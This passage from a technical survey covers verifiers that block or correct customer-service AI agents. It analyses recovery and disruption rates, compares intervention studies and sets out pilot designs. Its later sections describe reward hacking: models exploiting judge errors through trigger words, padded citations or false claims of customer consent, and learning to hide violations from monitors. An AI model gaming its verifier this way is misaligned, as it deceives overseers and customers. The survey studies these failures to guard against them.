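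The studies also differed in their models and in which steps they checked. Kang and colleagues mostly used much stronger models, which are probably better at finding violations and acting on a correction. PolicyGuard checks only calls that change records. Triad and Triad-Safety check every step, including harmless lookups, which requires more computation and creates more chances for false blocks. Sah and colleagues note that their verifiers sometimes confused the lookups that identify a customer with calls that change records.

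No experiment described here varies only the message. Researchers could save conversations at the moment of a block and continue each one several times with the same agent, customer script and verdict, changing only whether the agent receives a bare notice, a fixed error or a specific message. Including some false blocks would also show whether a more specific message makes the agent more likely to obey a verifier that is wrong.

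## Testing whether intervention helps more than it harms

A verifier that rescues one task and ruins another leaves the success rate unchanged, so a team has to count both rescued and ruined tasks. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to do this and reports experiments in which intervening often lowered the success rate.

### Recoveries and disruptions

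In this framework, the agent attempts each of N tasks once alone and once with intervention. Each task then falls into one of four groups:

| | Fails with intervention | Succeeds with intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Fails alone | A | C (recoveries) |
| Succeeds alone | B (disruptions) | D |

Three rates follow from the table:

- The failure rate p is (A + C) / N, the share of tasks the agent fails alone.
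- The recovery rate r is C / (A + C), the share of those failures that become successes.
- The disruption rate d is B / (B + D), the share of successes that become failures.

The success rate changes by (C − B) / N. Because C equals Npr and B equals N(1 − p)d, this change is

pr − (1 − p)d.

It is positive when pr is greater than (1 − p)d. Moving the terms in p to one side gives p(r + d) > d, so intervention helps when

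p > d / (r + d).

When an agent rarely fails, even a low rate of harmful interventions can outweigh the benefit, because most of its tasks would have succeeded without the verifier. For example, if the fraction of failing tasks the verifier rescues (r) equals the fraction of otherwise successful tasks it ruins (d), intervention helps only an agent that would fail more than half of its tasks on its own.

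Vasudev and colleagues ran a pilot on 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent carries out chores. Without intervention, the agent, Qwen-3-8B, failed 89% of the time. Intervention recovered 12% of the failures and disrupted 56% of the successes, so the failure rate above which it helps was 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. The expected gain was 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045, or about 4.5 percentage points. Intervention helped even though the disruption rate was nearly five times the recovery rate, because failures outnumbered successes by about eight to one.

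This evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. They are consistent with 150 runs (50 tasks with three random seeds each), in which the agent alone succeeded only 16 times and there were 16 recoveries and 9 disruptions. If recoveries and disruptions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time.

The threshold also adds nothing when a team applies it to the runs that supplied r and d, because it is then equivalent to C > B. It is useful only for predicting results on new runs, and only if r and d stay similar. In the full test on 202 ALFWorld tasks, the agent alone succeeded 5.8% of the time, compared with 10.7% in the pilot. The best of four kinds of intervention raised the full-test success rate by 2.8 percentage points (p = 0.014). If that p-value does not already account for testing four kinds, a standard correction would raise it to about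 0.056.

### A good predictor that made agents worse

The second model in these experiments, which Vasudev and colleagues call a critic, predicted task failure, not policy breaches. They trained this 0.6-billion-parameter model on steps from earlier runs, labelling each step with its run's final outcome. A correct step in a run that later failed therefore counted as a sign of failure.

On new tasks, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94, which means it rated a random step from a failed run as riskier than one from a successful run 94% of the time.

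The software intervened when the predicted risk of failure exceeded 60%, up to three times per task. In the rollback version, it undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again. In the append version, it left the action in place and warned the agent that it might be about to fail. Vasudev and colleagues ran each version with the critic's raw scores and with scores they had calibrated to reduce overconfidence.

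The benchmarks were ALFWorld, HotPotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and GAIA (tasks for a general assistant, such as web research). The table gives success rates, with the range across the four kinds of intervention:

| Benchmark and agent | Alone | With intervention |
|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
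| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

With uncalibrated rollback, MiniMax's success rate on HotPotQA fell from 64% to 38%. The share of its runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%, as repeated interventions used up the limited number of steps. GLM's changes on HotPotQA were small enough to be due to chance.

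All the disruptions on HotPotQA came from interventions in the first two steps, on questions the agent answered almost immediately without the critic. In one case, Qwen could already name the star of the sitcom *Roseanne* who appears in *Scream 2*. After the critic interrupted, Qwen started searching and ran out of steps before giving the answer. Vasudev and colleagues recommend not intervening that early. But this rule can backfire, since restricting rollback to later steps lowered Qwen's success rate to 4.3% in their ALFWorld tests.

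The paper's totals for recoveries and disruptions are hard to reconcile with these success rates. For MiniMax, it lists 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions across HotPotQA and GAIA, which would nearly cancel out. The success rates are therefore safer evidence than each agent's r and d values.

### What the AUROC could hide

One reason a high AUROC may not help is that it compares steps from different tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempts two coding tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that assigns low risk to every run of the first task and high risk to every run of the second has an AUROC of 0.90. Within either task its AUROC is 0.50, so it cannot identify which runs need help.

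In the data studied, monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55 within a task early in a run. Stopping runs early began to help more than it harmed at about 0.84 to 0.93. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) similarly reports that a score based only on how often other models failed a coding task reached 0.92, while predictors that read the run reached about 0.62.

Vasudev and colleagues do not report AUROC within individual tasks, and their test set contained only 21 tasks. Their critic may therefore have learned to recognize hard tasks more than failing runs.

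### Random timing, silence and richer feedback

To find out whether bad timing caused the losses, Vasudev and colleagues compared the critic with simpler rules on HotPotQA, using Qwen and calibrated rollback:

| When the software intervened | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| At a random 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| At a random 50% of steps | 41.7% |
| At random, as often as the critic would | 49.0% |
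| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |
| When the critic's risk score exceeded 60% | 51.0% |
| When it exceeded 70% | 54.0% |

The critic did only slightly better than random interruptions at the same rate, which suggests that the interruptions themselves caused most of the harm. A larger critic would not obviously help, since the best of four versions with 14 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.927, slightly below the small critic's.

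Removing the warning text changed success rates by only 1 to 3 points, up for some agents and down for others. Appending a warning with no text should not affect the run, but Qwen scored 52% in this condition and 57% alone. Unless the software changed something else, the 5-point gap is random variation.

When the agent's own model wrote a longer message about the flagged action, Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57% it achieved alone, but MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. The published template for these messages tells the agent to stop, reconsider and try a different approach, but doesn't identify an error.

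More specific advice can work better. *RIPPLE* (2026) describes a test on coding agents that continued each run from the same point and changed only the critique. A full critique, with a diagnosis and a direction for the repair, raised the recovery rate by 23.1 points compared with no critique. A generic one of similar length and style raised it by 2.2 points, and one that pointed in the wrong direction lowered it by 14.2. ("How feedback enters the agent's context and changes what it does" discusses why agents respond badly to some messages.)

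### Recoveries and disruptions by chance

An agent's results vary between runs even without intervention, and this variation appears in a two-by-two table as recoveries and disruptions. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability q, two independent runs will show a failure followed by a success with probability (1 − q)q, and a success followed by a failure with the same probability.

Suppose an agent always succeeds at 40 of 100 tasks, always fails at 20, and succeeds half the time at the other 40. A second run without any verifier would produce, on average, 10 recoveries and 10 disruptions, for a recovery rate r of 25% (10 of 40 failures) and a disruption rate d of 17% (10 of 60 successes). The threshold d / (r + d) would be 40%, the same as the agent's failure rate. So if a verifier has no effect, whether the pilot falls above or below the threshold is a matter of chance.

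The disruption rate is especially misleading when the agent rarely succeeds. If every task in the ALFWorld pilot had the same 10.7% chance of success, about 89% of the successful runs would have failed on a second attempt even without a critic. The observed disruption rate of 56% alone is therefore not evidence of harm.

These changes of outcome are common. In the coding and general-assistant data that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, between 22% and 41% of model-task pairs had both successes and failures over repeated runs.

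The HotPotQA experiments allow a rough estimate too. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that Qwen's success rate would rise from 57% to 68% if someone could always pick the better of two finished runs. They call these runs "two completed trajectories" and don't state that both were unassisted, but a related analysis compares runs with different seeds, which suggests that they were.

If so, Qwen's outcome changed between runs on about 22% of the questions, because picking the better of two runs improves the outcome on half of the questions that changed. Rerunning Qwen without a critic would therefore produce about 11 apparent recoveries and 11 apparent disruptions per 100 questions. In one comparison with the critic, on 100 questions, there were 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The estimate of 11 each way is uncertain, because the related analysis implies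 about 5.

Agents also correct some of their own errors during a run. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that agents operating computers and websites corrected 725 of 1,403 errors without outside help, typically within two or three steps. If a verifier intervened just before such a correction, the correction would be wrongly attributed to the verifier. Self-correction is less useful for tool calls that change records, because by the time an agent notices that it made a booking without the user's confirmation, the record has already changed.

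### Comparing the baseline with itself

A team can measure this background variation by running the unassisted agent twice on the same tasks. Suppose 8 tasks pass only in the first run and 8 pass only in the second, while the run with the verifier shows 15 recoveries and 9 disruptions. The best estimate is then 7 extra recoveries and 1 extra disruption. The net gain is 6 tasks with or without this correction, so the second baseline mainly shows how many of the recoveries and disruptions would have happened without the verifier.

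This comparison is still needed when the sampling temperature is set to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely next token. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran identical coding agents ten times on 500 tasks. Scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst runs, and the variation persisted at temperature zero. In four trials by Kang and colleagues, also at temperature zero, Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own scored between 66% and 76% on 50 airline tasks.

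Repeated trials also help identify which tasks the verifier harms. On the task where the verifier wrongly blocked the agent despite a clear "yes", the agent succeeded in all four trials alone and in one of four with the verifier. If the verifier had no effect, five successes spread at random across the eight trials would still produce such a drop about 7% of the time, and the chance of seeing one somewhere among 50 tasks is higher. The transcript makes the case for harm much stronger because it shows the mistaken block.

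Without such a transcript, a team can split its trials in half, list the tasks that seem harmed in the first half, and check whether the agent still does worse on them in the second. Shi and Assunção used this method to test whether some coding models were really better on particular tasks.

### PolicyGuard's results by task type

PolicyGuard did better than Vasudev and colleagues' critic, but almost all of its gain came from refusal tasks. The table shows the share of airline tasks that succeeded in all four trials. ToolGuard is the generated-code guard described earlier, and each PolicyGuard verifier used the same model as its agent.

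| Agent and task type | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, 24 refusal tasks | 75.0% | 87.5% | 100% |
| GPT 5.4, 26 action tasks | 19.2% | 19.2% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, refusal | 95.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, action | 50.0% | 19.2% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, refusal | 75.0% | 79.2% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, action | 23.1% | 11.5% | 23.1% |

ToolGuard shows why refusal and action tasks need separate scores. It improved refusals for all three agents, but its false blocks made Sonnet and Gemini fail so many action tasks that their overall scores fell by 14 and 4 points, while GPT 5.4's rose by 6. Averaged over single trials, ToolGuard lowered success by 6.5 points for GPT 5.4, 23.0 for Sonnet and 19.0 for Gemini.

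PolicyGuard's overall gain was 12 points for GPT 5.4 (95% confidence interval 2 to 24), 12 for Gemini (0 to 26) and 6 for Sonnet. Kang and colleagues ran four more trials with Sonnet because it had the least room to improve. Over all eight trials, PolicyGuard raised Sonnet's average success rate by 4 points (0.5 to 7.5), which is a different measure from success in every trial.

Pooling the three agents gives 150 combinations of agent and task, which fit into the recovery and disruption framework if "success" means success in all four trials:

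| Task type | Failures alone | Recoveries | Successes alone | Disruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 13 | 13 | 59 | 0 |
| Action | 54 | 7 | 24 | 5 |

The refusal result is clear (p < 0.001). The difference between 7 recoveries and 5 disruptions on action tasks could easily be chance (p = 0.56), so it doesn't show that intervention helps on those tasks or that it is harmless. Counting the same 50 tasks as new evidence for each agent probably makes the refusal result look somewhat more certain than it is.

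Whether the verifier helps overall in deployment depends on how many requests should be refused. About half of the benchmark's tasks are refusals. Suppose that only 5% of an airline's customers ask for something forbidden, and that the verifier improves those cases by 18 points but worsens the rest by 2. The overall change is 0.05 × 18 − 0.95 × 2, a loss of 1 point. The airline might still accept this loss if a forbidden refund costs far more than a failed booking.

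### How both results can be true

Vasudev and colleagues' critic and PolicyGuard differ in nearly every respect that could affect the outcome:

| | Critic | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any step with a high predicted risk of failure | A pending call that would change a record |
| Evidence | Patterns learned from earlier runs | The policy, the conversation and lookup results |
| Message | A general warning | The missing step, with values from the conversation |
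| Agents | Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7, MiniMax-M2.1 | GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro |

The critic interrupted more often than PolicyGuard. With uncalibrated scores, it intervened between 2.4 and 2.8 times per task, depending on the agent, while PolicyGuard blocked between 0.5 and 0.9 calls per run. PolicyGuard also judged a narrower question. The conversation usually shows whether the customer agreed to a booking, but one can seldom tell from an early search step whether the final answer will be wrong.

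The goals also differ. On a refusal task, a block can secure the correct outcome even if the agent learns nothing from the message, whereas blocking a wrong answer to a HotPotQA question does not supply the right one. This may explain why PolicyGuard gained so much on refusals and so little on action tasks, where the agent still has to complete the task after a block.

None of these differences guarantees a benefit. PolicyGuard's first retail version had the same trigger and sent specific messages, yet the agent did much better without it. No experiment has changed the trigger, evidence, message and agent one at a time.

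*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of when to intervene in customer service. At each tool call in τ-bench's retail tasks, software randomly decided whether to run the call directly or have GPT-6 Luna review it first. The reviewer could approve the call, replace it or ask the customer for more information. Because the assignment was random, later differences in success reflect the review and not the difficulty of the reviewed calls.

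For GPT-5 nano, a small agent, reviews of both read-only and mutating calls raised task success on average. The benefit was clear for cancelling orders and changing items, but not for changing payments. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing read-only calls had almost no effect on average, although reviewing lookups of account details helped.

Sawarni and colleagues then tested nine review rules for GPT-5 nano, such as "review every order lookup and nothing else", in 456 runs each. All nine had positive estimated gains in task success. The reviewer ran at a high reasoning setting and could rewrite the small agent's calls, so part of the gain may come from a more capable model doing some of the work. The experiment did not measure whether the agent followed every step of the policy.

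### Choosing among finished runs

Instead of correcting a run midway, a system could complete several runs and keep the best one. This never derails a run that was going well. On HotPotQA, Vasudev and colleagues compared an ideal selector, which always recognizes the better of two runs, with an ideal critic, which intervenes only in runs that would otherwise fail:

| Agent | Alone | Ideal critic | Ideal choice between two runs |
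|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

They attribute the difference to the harm done by disturbing a run in progress. Both ideals also benefit from chance. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time on every task will succeed at least once in two attempts 91% of the time, even if it learns nothing between them.

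Real selectors perform much worse than an ideal one. When only one of two runs had succeeded, Vasudev and colleagues' critic picked it in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen. These samples are too small to show whether selection works with this critic, but they give no reason to expect the gains an ideal selector would produce. Selection also cannot help when the agent misreads the same rule in every run.

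It is seldom possible to choose between finished runs of a live customer conversation. The customer would have to have the conversation twice, and would be answering different questions the second time. The agent may also have booked a flight or issued a refund by the end of a run. A simulated customer could take part in the extra runs, but its answers would not show whether the real customer agrees to the price.

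Selection is more practical for tasks that need no further replies from the user, such as processing a written claim on a copy of the database. In a live conversation, an agent could still draft several replies or tool calls for one turn and let a verifier choose one before any takes effect. This avoids repeating the conversation, but the verifier must judge an unfinished run, as it does when it blocks a call.

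### A pilot for one organisation

An organisation can test its own verifier in stages, fixing the measures and the stopping rule before it sees any results:

1. Start with a log-only stage. The verifier judges real conversations, but its verdicts reach neither the agent nor the customer, and existing safeguards stay in place. People label a sample of passes and blocks, as "Measuring the verifier's error on policy-sensitive turns" describes. If too many blocks are wrong, the team improves the verifier before going further.
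2. Run matched arms in simulation. Each task runs with the agent alone, with the agent alone again, and with the verifier. The model, tools, customer script and step limit stay the same, and every arm gets several trials. A fourth arm could replace the verifier's messages with a bare notice that the call did not run, to separate the effect of the block from that of the advice.
3. Report refusal and action tasks separately. For each type, give the success rate, success in every trial, recoveries and disruptions beyond those between the two baselines, and hidden violations such as skipped confirmations. Include transfers to a human, extra turns and running costs.
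4. Move to a small live trial. The software assigns whole conversations at random to the agent alone or the agent with the verifier. In both groups, a person approves the most consequential calls.

*Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) describes a similar way of matching arms, in which researchers change one intervention at a time on the same tasks and repeats. They fix the labels for each kind of failure before looking at the matched outcomes, so the results cannot influence the labels.

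Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, which is enough to detect a large harm but not a modest effect. If the outcome differs between arms on 20% of tasks and each task is run once per arm, 50 tasks give an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 17 percentage points. Detecting a 10-point change takes about 150 tasks, and a 5-point change about 620. These numbers apply to each task type separately. Running each task several times reduces the number of tasks needed by averaging out some of the chance variation, but repeating a few tasks many times reveals little about requests the pilot left out.

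The stopping rule should protect action tasks, where ToolGuard caused harm. The team could check the simulated results at four planned points and count each action task once, as better with the verifier, worse with it or unchanged. If the verifier has no effect, a changed task is equally likely to be better or worse. At each check, the team would stop if an excess of worse tasks at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance less than 1.25% of the time. This keeps the risk of a false alarm below 5% over all four checks. With 20 changed tasks, the team would stop if 16 or more were worse.

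In the live trial, the team can apply the same limit to the difference in completed requests between the two groups. It should also pause the trial at once if a verifier's message leads the agent to make a harmful change, such as cancelling the wrong booking.

The verifier could still be harmful even if the test runs to the end without being stopped. Before a full launch, the team could require the results to rule out a loss of more than 3 points on action tasks. If the verifier has no effect and 20% of outcomes differ between arms, ruling out that loss takes about 1,400 action tasks, each run once per arm.

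## Training the agent on the verifier's verdicts

If a verifier passes such a pilot, an organisation may want to train the agent on its verdicts so that the agent breaks the policy less often. Errors then matter more, because training changes the model. A wrong remediation message affects only one conversation, but whatever the model learns from wrong verdicts carries over into every later conversation, including those without a verifier.

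Verdicts can serve as rewards that determine which of the agent's attempts become more likely. They can also supply training examples when the agent learns to imitate conversations that a verifier has corrected.

### How a steady error becomes a habit

In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks, and software adjusts it to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. One common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model attempt the same task several times. It makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The strength of the push on each attempt is

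(reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the verifier accepts only the word "yes" as consent, and the agent books the same flight in four practice conversations, each time after a full summary. In two, it asks "Shall I book this?" and the customer answers "Sure, go ahead". In the other two, it asks the customer to type "yes", and the customer does. All four bookings comply with the policy, but the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the pushes are −1, −1, +1 and +1. Training steers the agent away from asking "Shall I book this?" and towards demanding the word "yes", so it may end up asking customers to confirm again after they have plainly agreed.

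The agent would not learn this habit from random errors. If the verifier rejected half of all valid confirmations at random, both questions would earn the same reward on average. Random errors mainly weaken the signal by shrinking the average difference in reward between a compliant and a violating attempt from 1 to Youden's J (recall plus specificity minus 1).

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models on arithmetic, adding false rejections or false passes to an otherwise exact checker. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the models learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as with a correct checker. Consistent false passes did more damage. When the checker passed any answer containing "Certainly", the models added the word and stopped improving early. When it passed any answer containing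 "python", they wrote code-like text with an arbitrary number as its result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the final accuracy as 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

By this pattern, the verifier that requires a "yes" would make the agent tiresome but still compliant. A verifier that accepts the agent's own claims as evidence is more dangerous, because the agent could earn the reward by writing "As you have confirmed, I'll book it now" when the user has confirmed nothing. Tests before training might miss this problem if the untrained agent rarely writes such a sentence.

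### Rising flags in PROBE

In PROBE, Mishra and colleagues observed a model exploiting a judge's errors. They trained this model, the simulated customer, by rewarding it for provoking violations, and kept the agent it talked to fixed. For four of the rules, the reward depended partly on the judge that mostly raised false alarms when compared with human labels.

During GRPO training, the judge's flags for missing confirmations rose from 133 to 302. A deterministic check for record changes without an earlier confirmation supported none of these flags. The customer had apparently learned to produce conversations that the judge misread.

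The researchers saw no such rise with DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains the model to prefer the best-scoring attempt in each group over the worst. This may be because DPO uses only the order of the scores, while GRPO also responds to their size. But the study evaluated only one trained model per method, so the difference could be due to chance. DPO also would not prevent the "yes" habit, because the verifier would still rank the wrong attempts first.

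The maximum length of the practice conversations also grew from 4 to 14 turns, which may have added some flags. The DPO run reached the same length without a similar rise in flags, so length alone probably doesn't explain the increase.

The result applies to the acting agent only by analogy. The customer gained from false alarms, whereas an agent would gain from avoiding them and from finding violations that the judge passes. This judge reported missing confirmations even when there was nothing to confirm, so an agent trained on its verdicts might learn to ask permission before every flight search.

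### Rewards that miss padding

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access policy allowed or blocked a tool call, citing features such as the user's role or the target domain. The true score, which a program could calculate exactly, rose when the model cited features that decided the case and fell when it cited irrelevant ones.

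The researchers then trained the model with simplified verifiers while the exact program scored every attempt. The true score was 0.731 before training. The last column shows how often each verifier preferred the worse of two test explanations, counting ties as half:

| What the training verifier rewarded | Its own final score | True final score | Preferred the worse text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact true score | 0.871 | 0.871 | 0% |
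| Citing enough features to settle the case | 0.940 | 0.667 | 20.8% |
| Citing the deciding features, with no penalty for extras | 0.974 | 0.692 | 13.2% |
| Stating the right decision | 1.000 | 0.714 | 50.4% |

Neither of the middle two verifiers penalized padding, so the model learned to cite more features. In one example, it cited eight features when three decided the case. A customer-service verifier that checked for required disclosures but ignored needless ones could similarly teach an agent to recite every rule and price.

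The last verifier failed differently. The agent stated the right decision in almost every attempt, so all attempts in a group usually earned the same reward, and the agent learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

Using a language-model judge caused no measurable harm here, although the judge only had to identify which features an explanation cited. Training on the "enough features" reward lowered the true score in all ten repeat runs compared with exact training, but by widely varying amounts.

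Arunkumar and colleagues measured the values in the last column before any training. Those values, together with whether a verifier was too generous and how often its rewards were all the same, predicted the kind of failure that followed. An organisation could run a similar audit with pairs of conversations, including some with needless questions and some in which the agent falsely claims to have the customer's consent.

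### Judges compared with stronger judges and people

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and science questions. A judge rewarded each answer for meeting a list of criteria, and a panel of three stronger models checked the results. At regular intervals, the researchers counted the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met but the whole panel rejected.

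With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. The most common error, a third of the total, was accepting an answer that met only part of a compound criterion. The airline's confirmation rule is also compound, because the agent must list the details and obtain a "yes".

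Even with the stronger judge, training made the model's answers less accurate and less concise, though more complete. Strong judges using the criteria preferred the trained model, but judges without the criteria preferred the original. Similarly, an agent rewarded only for policy compliance could learn to refuse everything, so its reward would also have to depend on completing legitimate requests.

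There is less evidence from human checks. *ParaAgent* (2026) reports training a tool-using agent with a model judge that agreed with people on 81% to 89% of verdicts, depending on which quality it was judging. The comparison used 100 reference runs, so it could not show whether the trained agent had learned to exploit the judge.

Gupta and Joshi, whose search ran to September 2026, found no studies of how verifier errors affect the training of agents on long tasks. None of the experiments described here trains a customer-service agent on a policy verifier's verdicts and then has people check the agent's compliance.

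### Learning from corrected runs

Mei and colleagues tested whether a coding agent could keep the benefit of its critic after the critic was gone. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, meaning that they trained it further on chosen examples, using either its own runs with a larger model's corrections or runs by the larger model itself. Both sets covered the same 67 tasks. The table shows the share of tasks solved afterwards without a critic:

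| Training examples | New tasks from SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 23.6% |
| The larger model's runs | 39.5% | 7.9% |
| The agent's own corrected runs | 38.9% | 25.8% |

Both sets of examples helped equally on tasks like those in training. But imitating the larger model badly damaged performance on Terminal-Bench, which uses a different format and agent software. Mei and colleagues think training on the corrected runs avoided this because the agent produced every action in them, so the training changed its usual behaviour less.

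Corrected customer-service conversations could work the same way. PolicyGuard's recorded conversations leave out its blocks and messages, so each correction looks like the agent's own initiative. Corrections that follow correct blocks are good examples to imitate, but training would also teach the agent any needless steps it took after false blocks. People therefore need to check the blocks before using the conversations as training data.

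In *Rollout-Time Intervention*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained agents on corrected conversations, using the three domains of τ²-Bench among other tests. When every attempt at a task failed, a validator that knew the expected actions looked for the harmful step, and a corrector rewrote it in the agent's style. A third component rejected rewrites that the visible conversation did not justify. This check matters for compliance because an example in which the agent acts on a fact it never looked up would teach it to skip the lookup.

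The method outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning on all five of the paper's benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO raised the success rate of Qwen3-8B from 31.0% to 46.5% on airline tasks but left it at 36.8% on telecom. These scores measure task success, so they do not show whether the trained agents followed the procedure.

### Which steps the feedback reinforces

The wording of feedback can determine which parts of a run training strengthens. In self-distillation, one model reads the same attempt twice, once with only the original question and once with feedback added. Training then moves the model's behaviour without feedback towards its behaviour with it. For each token, the push is

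log(probability with feedback) − log(probability without feedback).

If feedback lowers a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.25, the push is ln(0.25/0.50), or about −0.69, and training makes the model less likely to write that token.

*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared kinds of feedback for training a small model on mathematics problems. Feedback that copied the model's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones pushed the model towards the correct steps and sharply away from the tokens around errors. A complete reference solution pushed the model away from almost every token, even in a fully correct attempt, because the solution was worded differently. Telling the model "This step is correct" without copying the step also suppressed correct work.

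Average accuracy reached 35.8% with step-by-step feedback, 30.6% with the reference solution and 19.7% with GRPO. The test had only 30 problems, and the researchers reported each method's best result on those same problems, so the figures are probably too high and the ranking is tentative.

For the unconfirmed booking, feedback of the first kind would keep the agent's lookups and questions and add the missing summary and request for a "yes". An ideal transcript written from scratch could discourage steps the agent had already performed correctly.

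Feedback can also become outdated as the agent improves. In *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents scored 68.6 on simulated science tasks when trained with a frozen critic, 79.1 with GRPO and no critic, and 82.9 when the critic was trained alongside them. The frozen critic still helped on web search tasks. The agent and the critic trained alongside it learned from the same external reward, and the researchers warn that both can inherit its errors.

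### Limiting the damage

When a program can assess a rule, deterministic checks are the simplest remedy. When Mishra and colleagues rescored PROBE with them, the unconfirmed changes disappeared from the results, and the best trained customers' coverage fell from 60% to 55% of the rules. A program can also be a poor reward if it checks the wrong thing. For example, one that searched for "yes" anywhere in the conversation would reward an agent for getting the customer to say "yes" to a question about seats.

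When the verifier's error rates are known, software can correct its rewards. If r is 1 for a pass and 0 for a block, and s is the verifier's recall, a standard correction is

corrected reward = (r − (1 − s)) / J.

If the verifier's errors are random, the corrected reward averages 1 for compliant attempts and 0 for violations. In GRPO, the correction has to come after the division by the standard deviation, because that division would otherwise cancel it. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) reports gains of up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in coding from correcting rewards with estimated error rates.

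This correction cannot remove the "yes" habit because the formula treats every pass alike and every block alike, so the attempts with "yes" still score higher than those with "go ahead". Gupta and Joshi found no test of such corrections against false passes that a model can learn to trigger. With a judge as weak as PROBE's, dividing by J would also greatly magnify random variation.

A separate verifier, used only for evaluation, can show when the agent has started to exploit the verifier it is trained on. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with the weak judge, that judge's scores were highest at or near the end of the runs, so they alone gave no reason to stop earlier. The panel's scores peaked much earlier, and on a separate medical benchmark the model had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

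*AppSci-Bench* (2026) applies this separation to airline agents by recording a judge's policy-compliance score without counting it in the final result. That removes the incentive to exploit the judge, but it also means the agent is not penalised for skipping a confirmation. A team can reward compliance and still keep a separate check by training on one verifier and evaluating with another.

The evaluation verifier should differ from the training verifier as much as possible, because models share many errors. If the team repeatedly uses the evaluation verifier to choose among trained agents, they will gradually select agents that benefit from its mistakes too. Training against a monitor can also teach a model to hide violations instead of avoiding them.

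Fresh human labels are therefore necessary after training, even if the verifier has not changed. Suppose its recall and specificity were both 95% before training, and the agent broke the policy on 5% of turns. Training leaves that violation rate unchanged but makes the violations harder to detect, so recall falls to 60%. The verifier now flags 7.75% of turns, and correcting with the old error rates gives a violation rate of

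(0.0775 − 0.05) / 0.90 ≈ 3.1%.

The team would conclude that training had removed more than a third of the violations.

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) found that judges' error rates changed between versions of coding agents even when the agents weren't trained on the judges' verdicts. Estimates of the difference between versions were off by 3.8 percentage points with uncorrected scores, and by 19.5 points when the scores were corrected with the older version's error rates. In a paired comparison with 80 human-labelled tasks, adding the judge's scores narrowed the confidence interval by only 5%, so the evaluation still relied mostly on human labels.

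Labelling should cover the trained agent's passes as well as its blocks, because reviewing only the blocks would miss any false passes the agent has newly learned to get. Occasional correct rewards during training may not prevent these false passes. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the arithmetic experiments, preventing collapse required the exact checker on every second training step, and the models still produced the word that had fooled the faulty checker.
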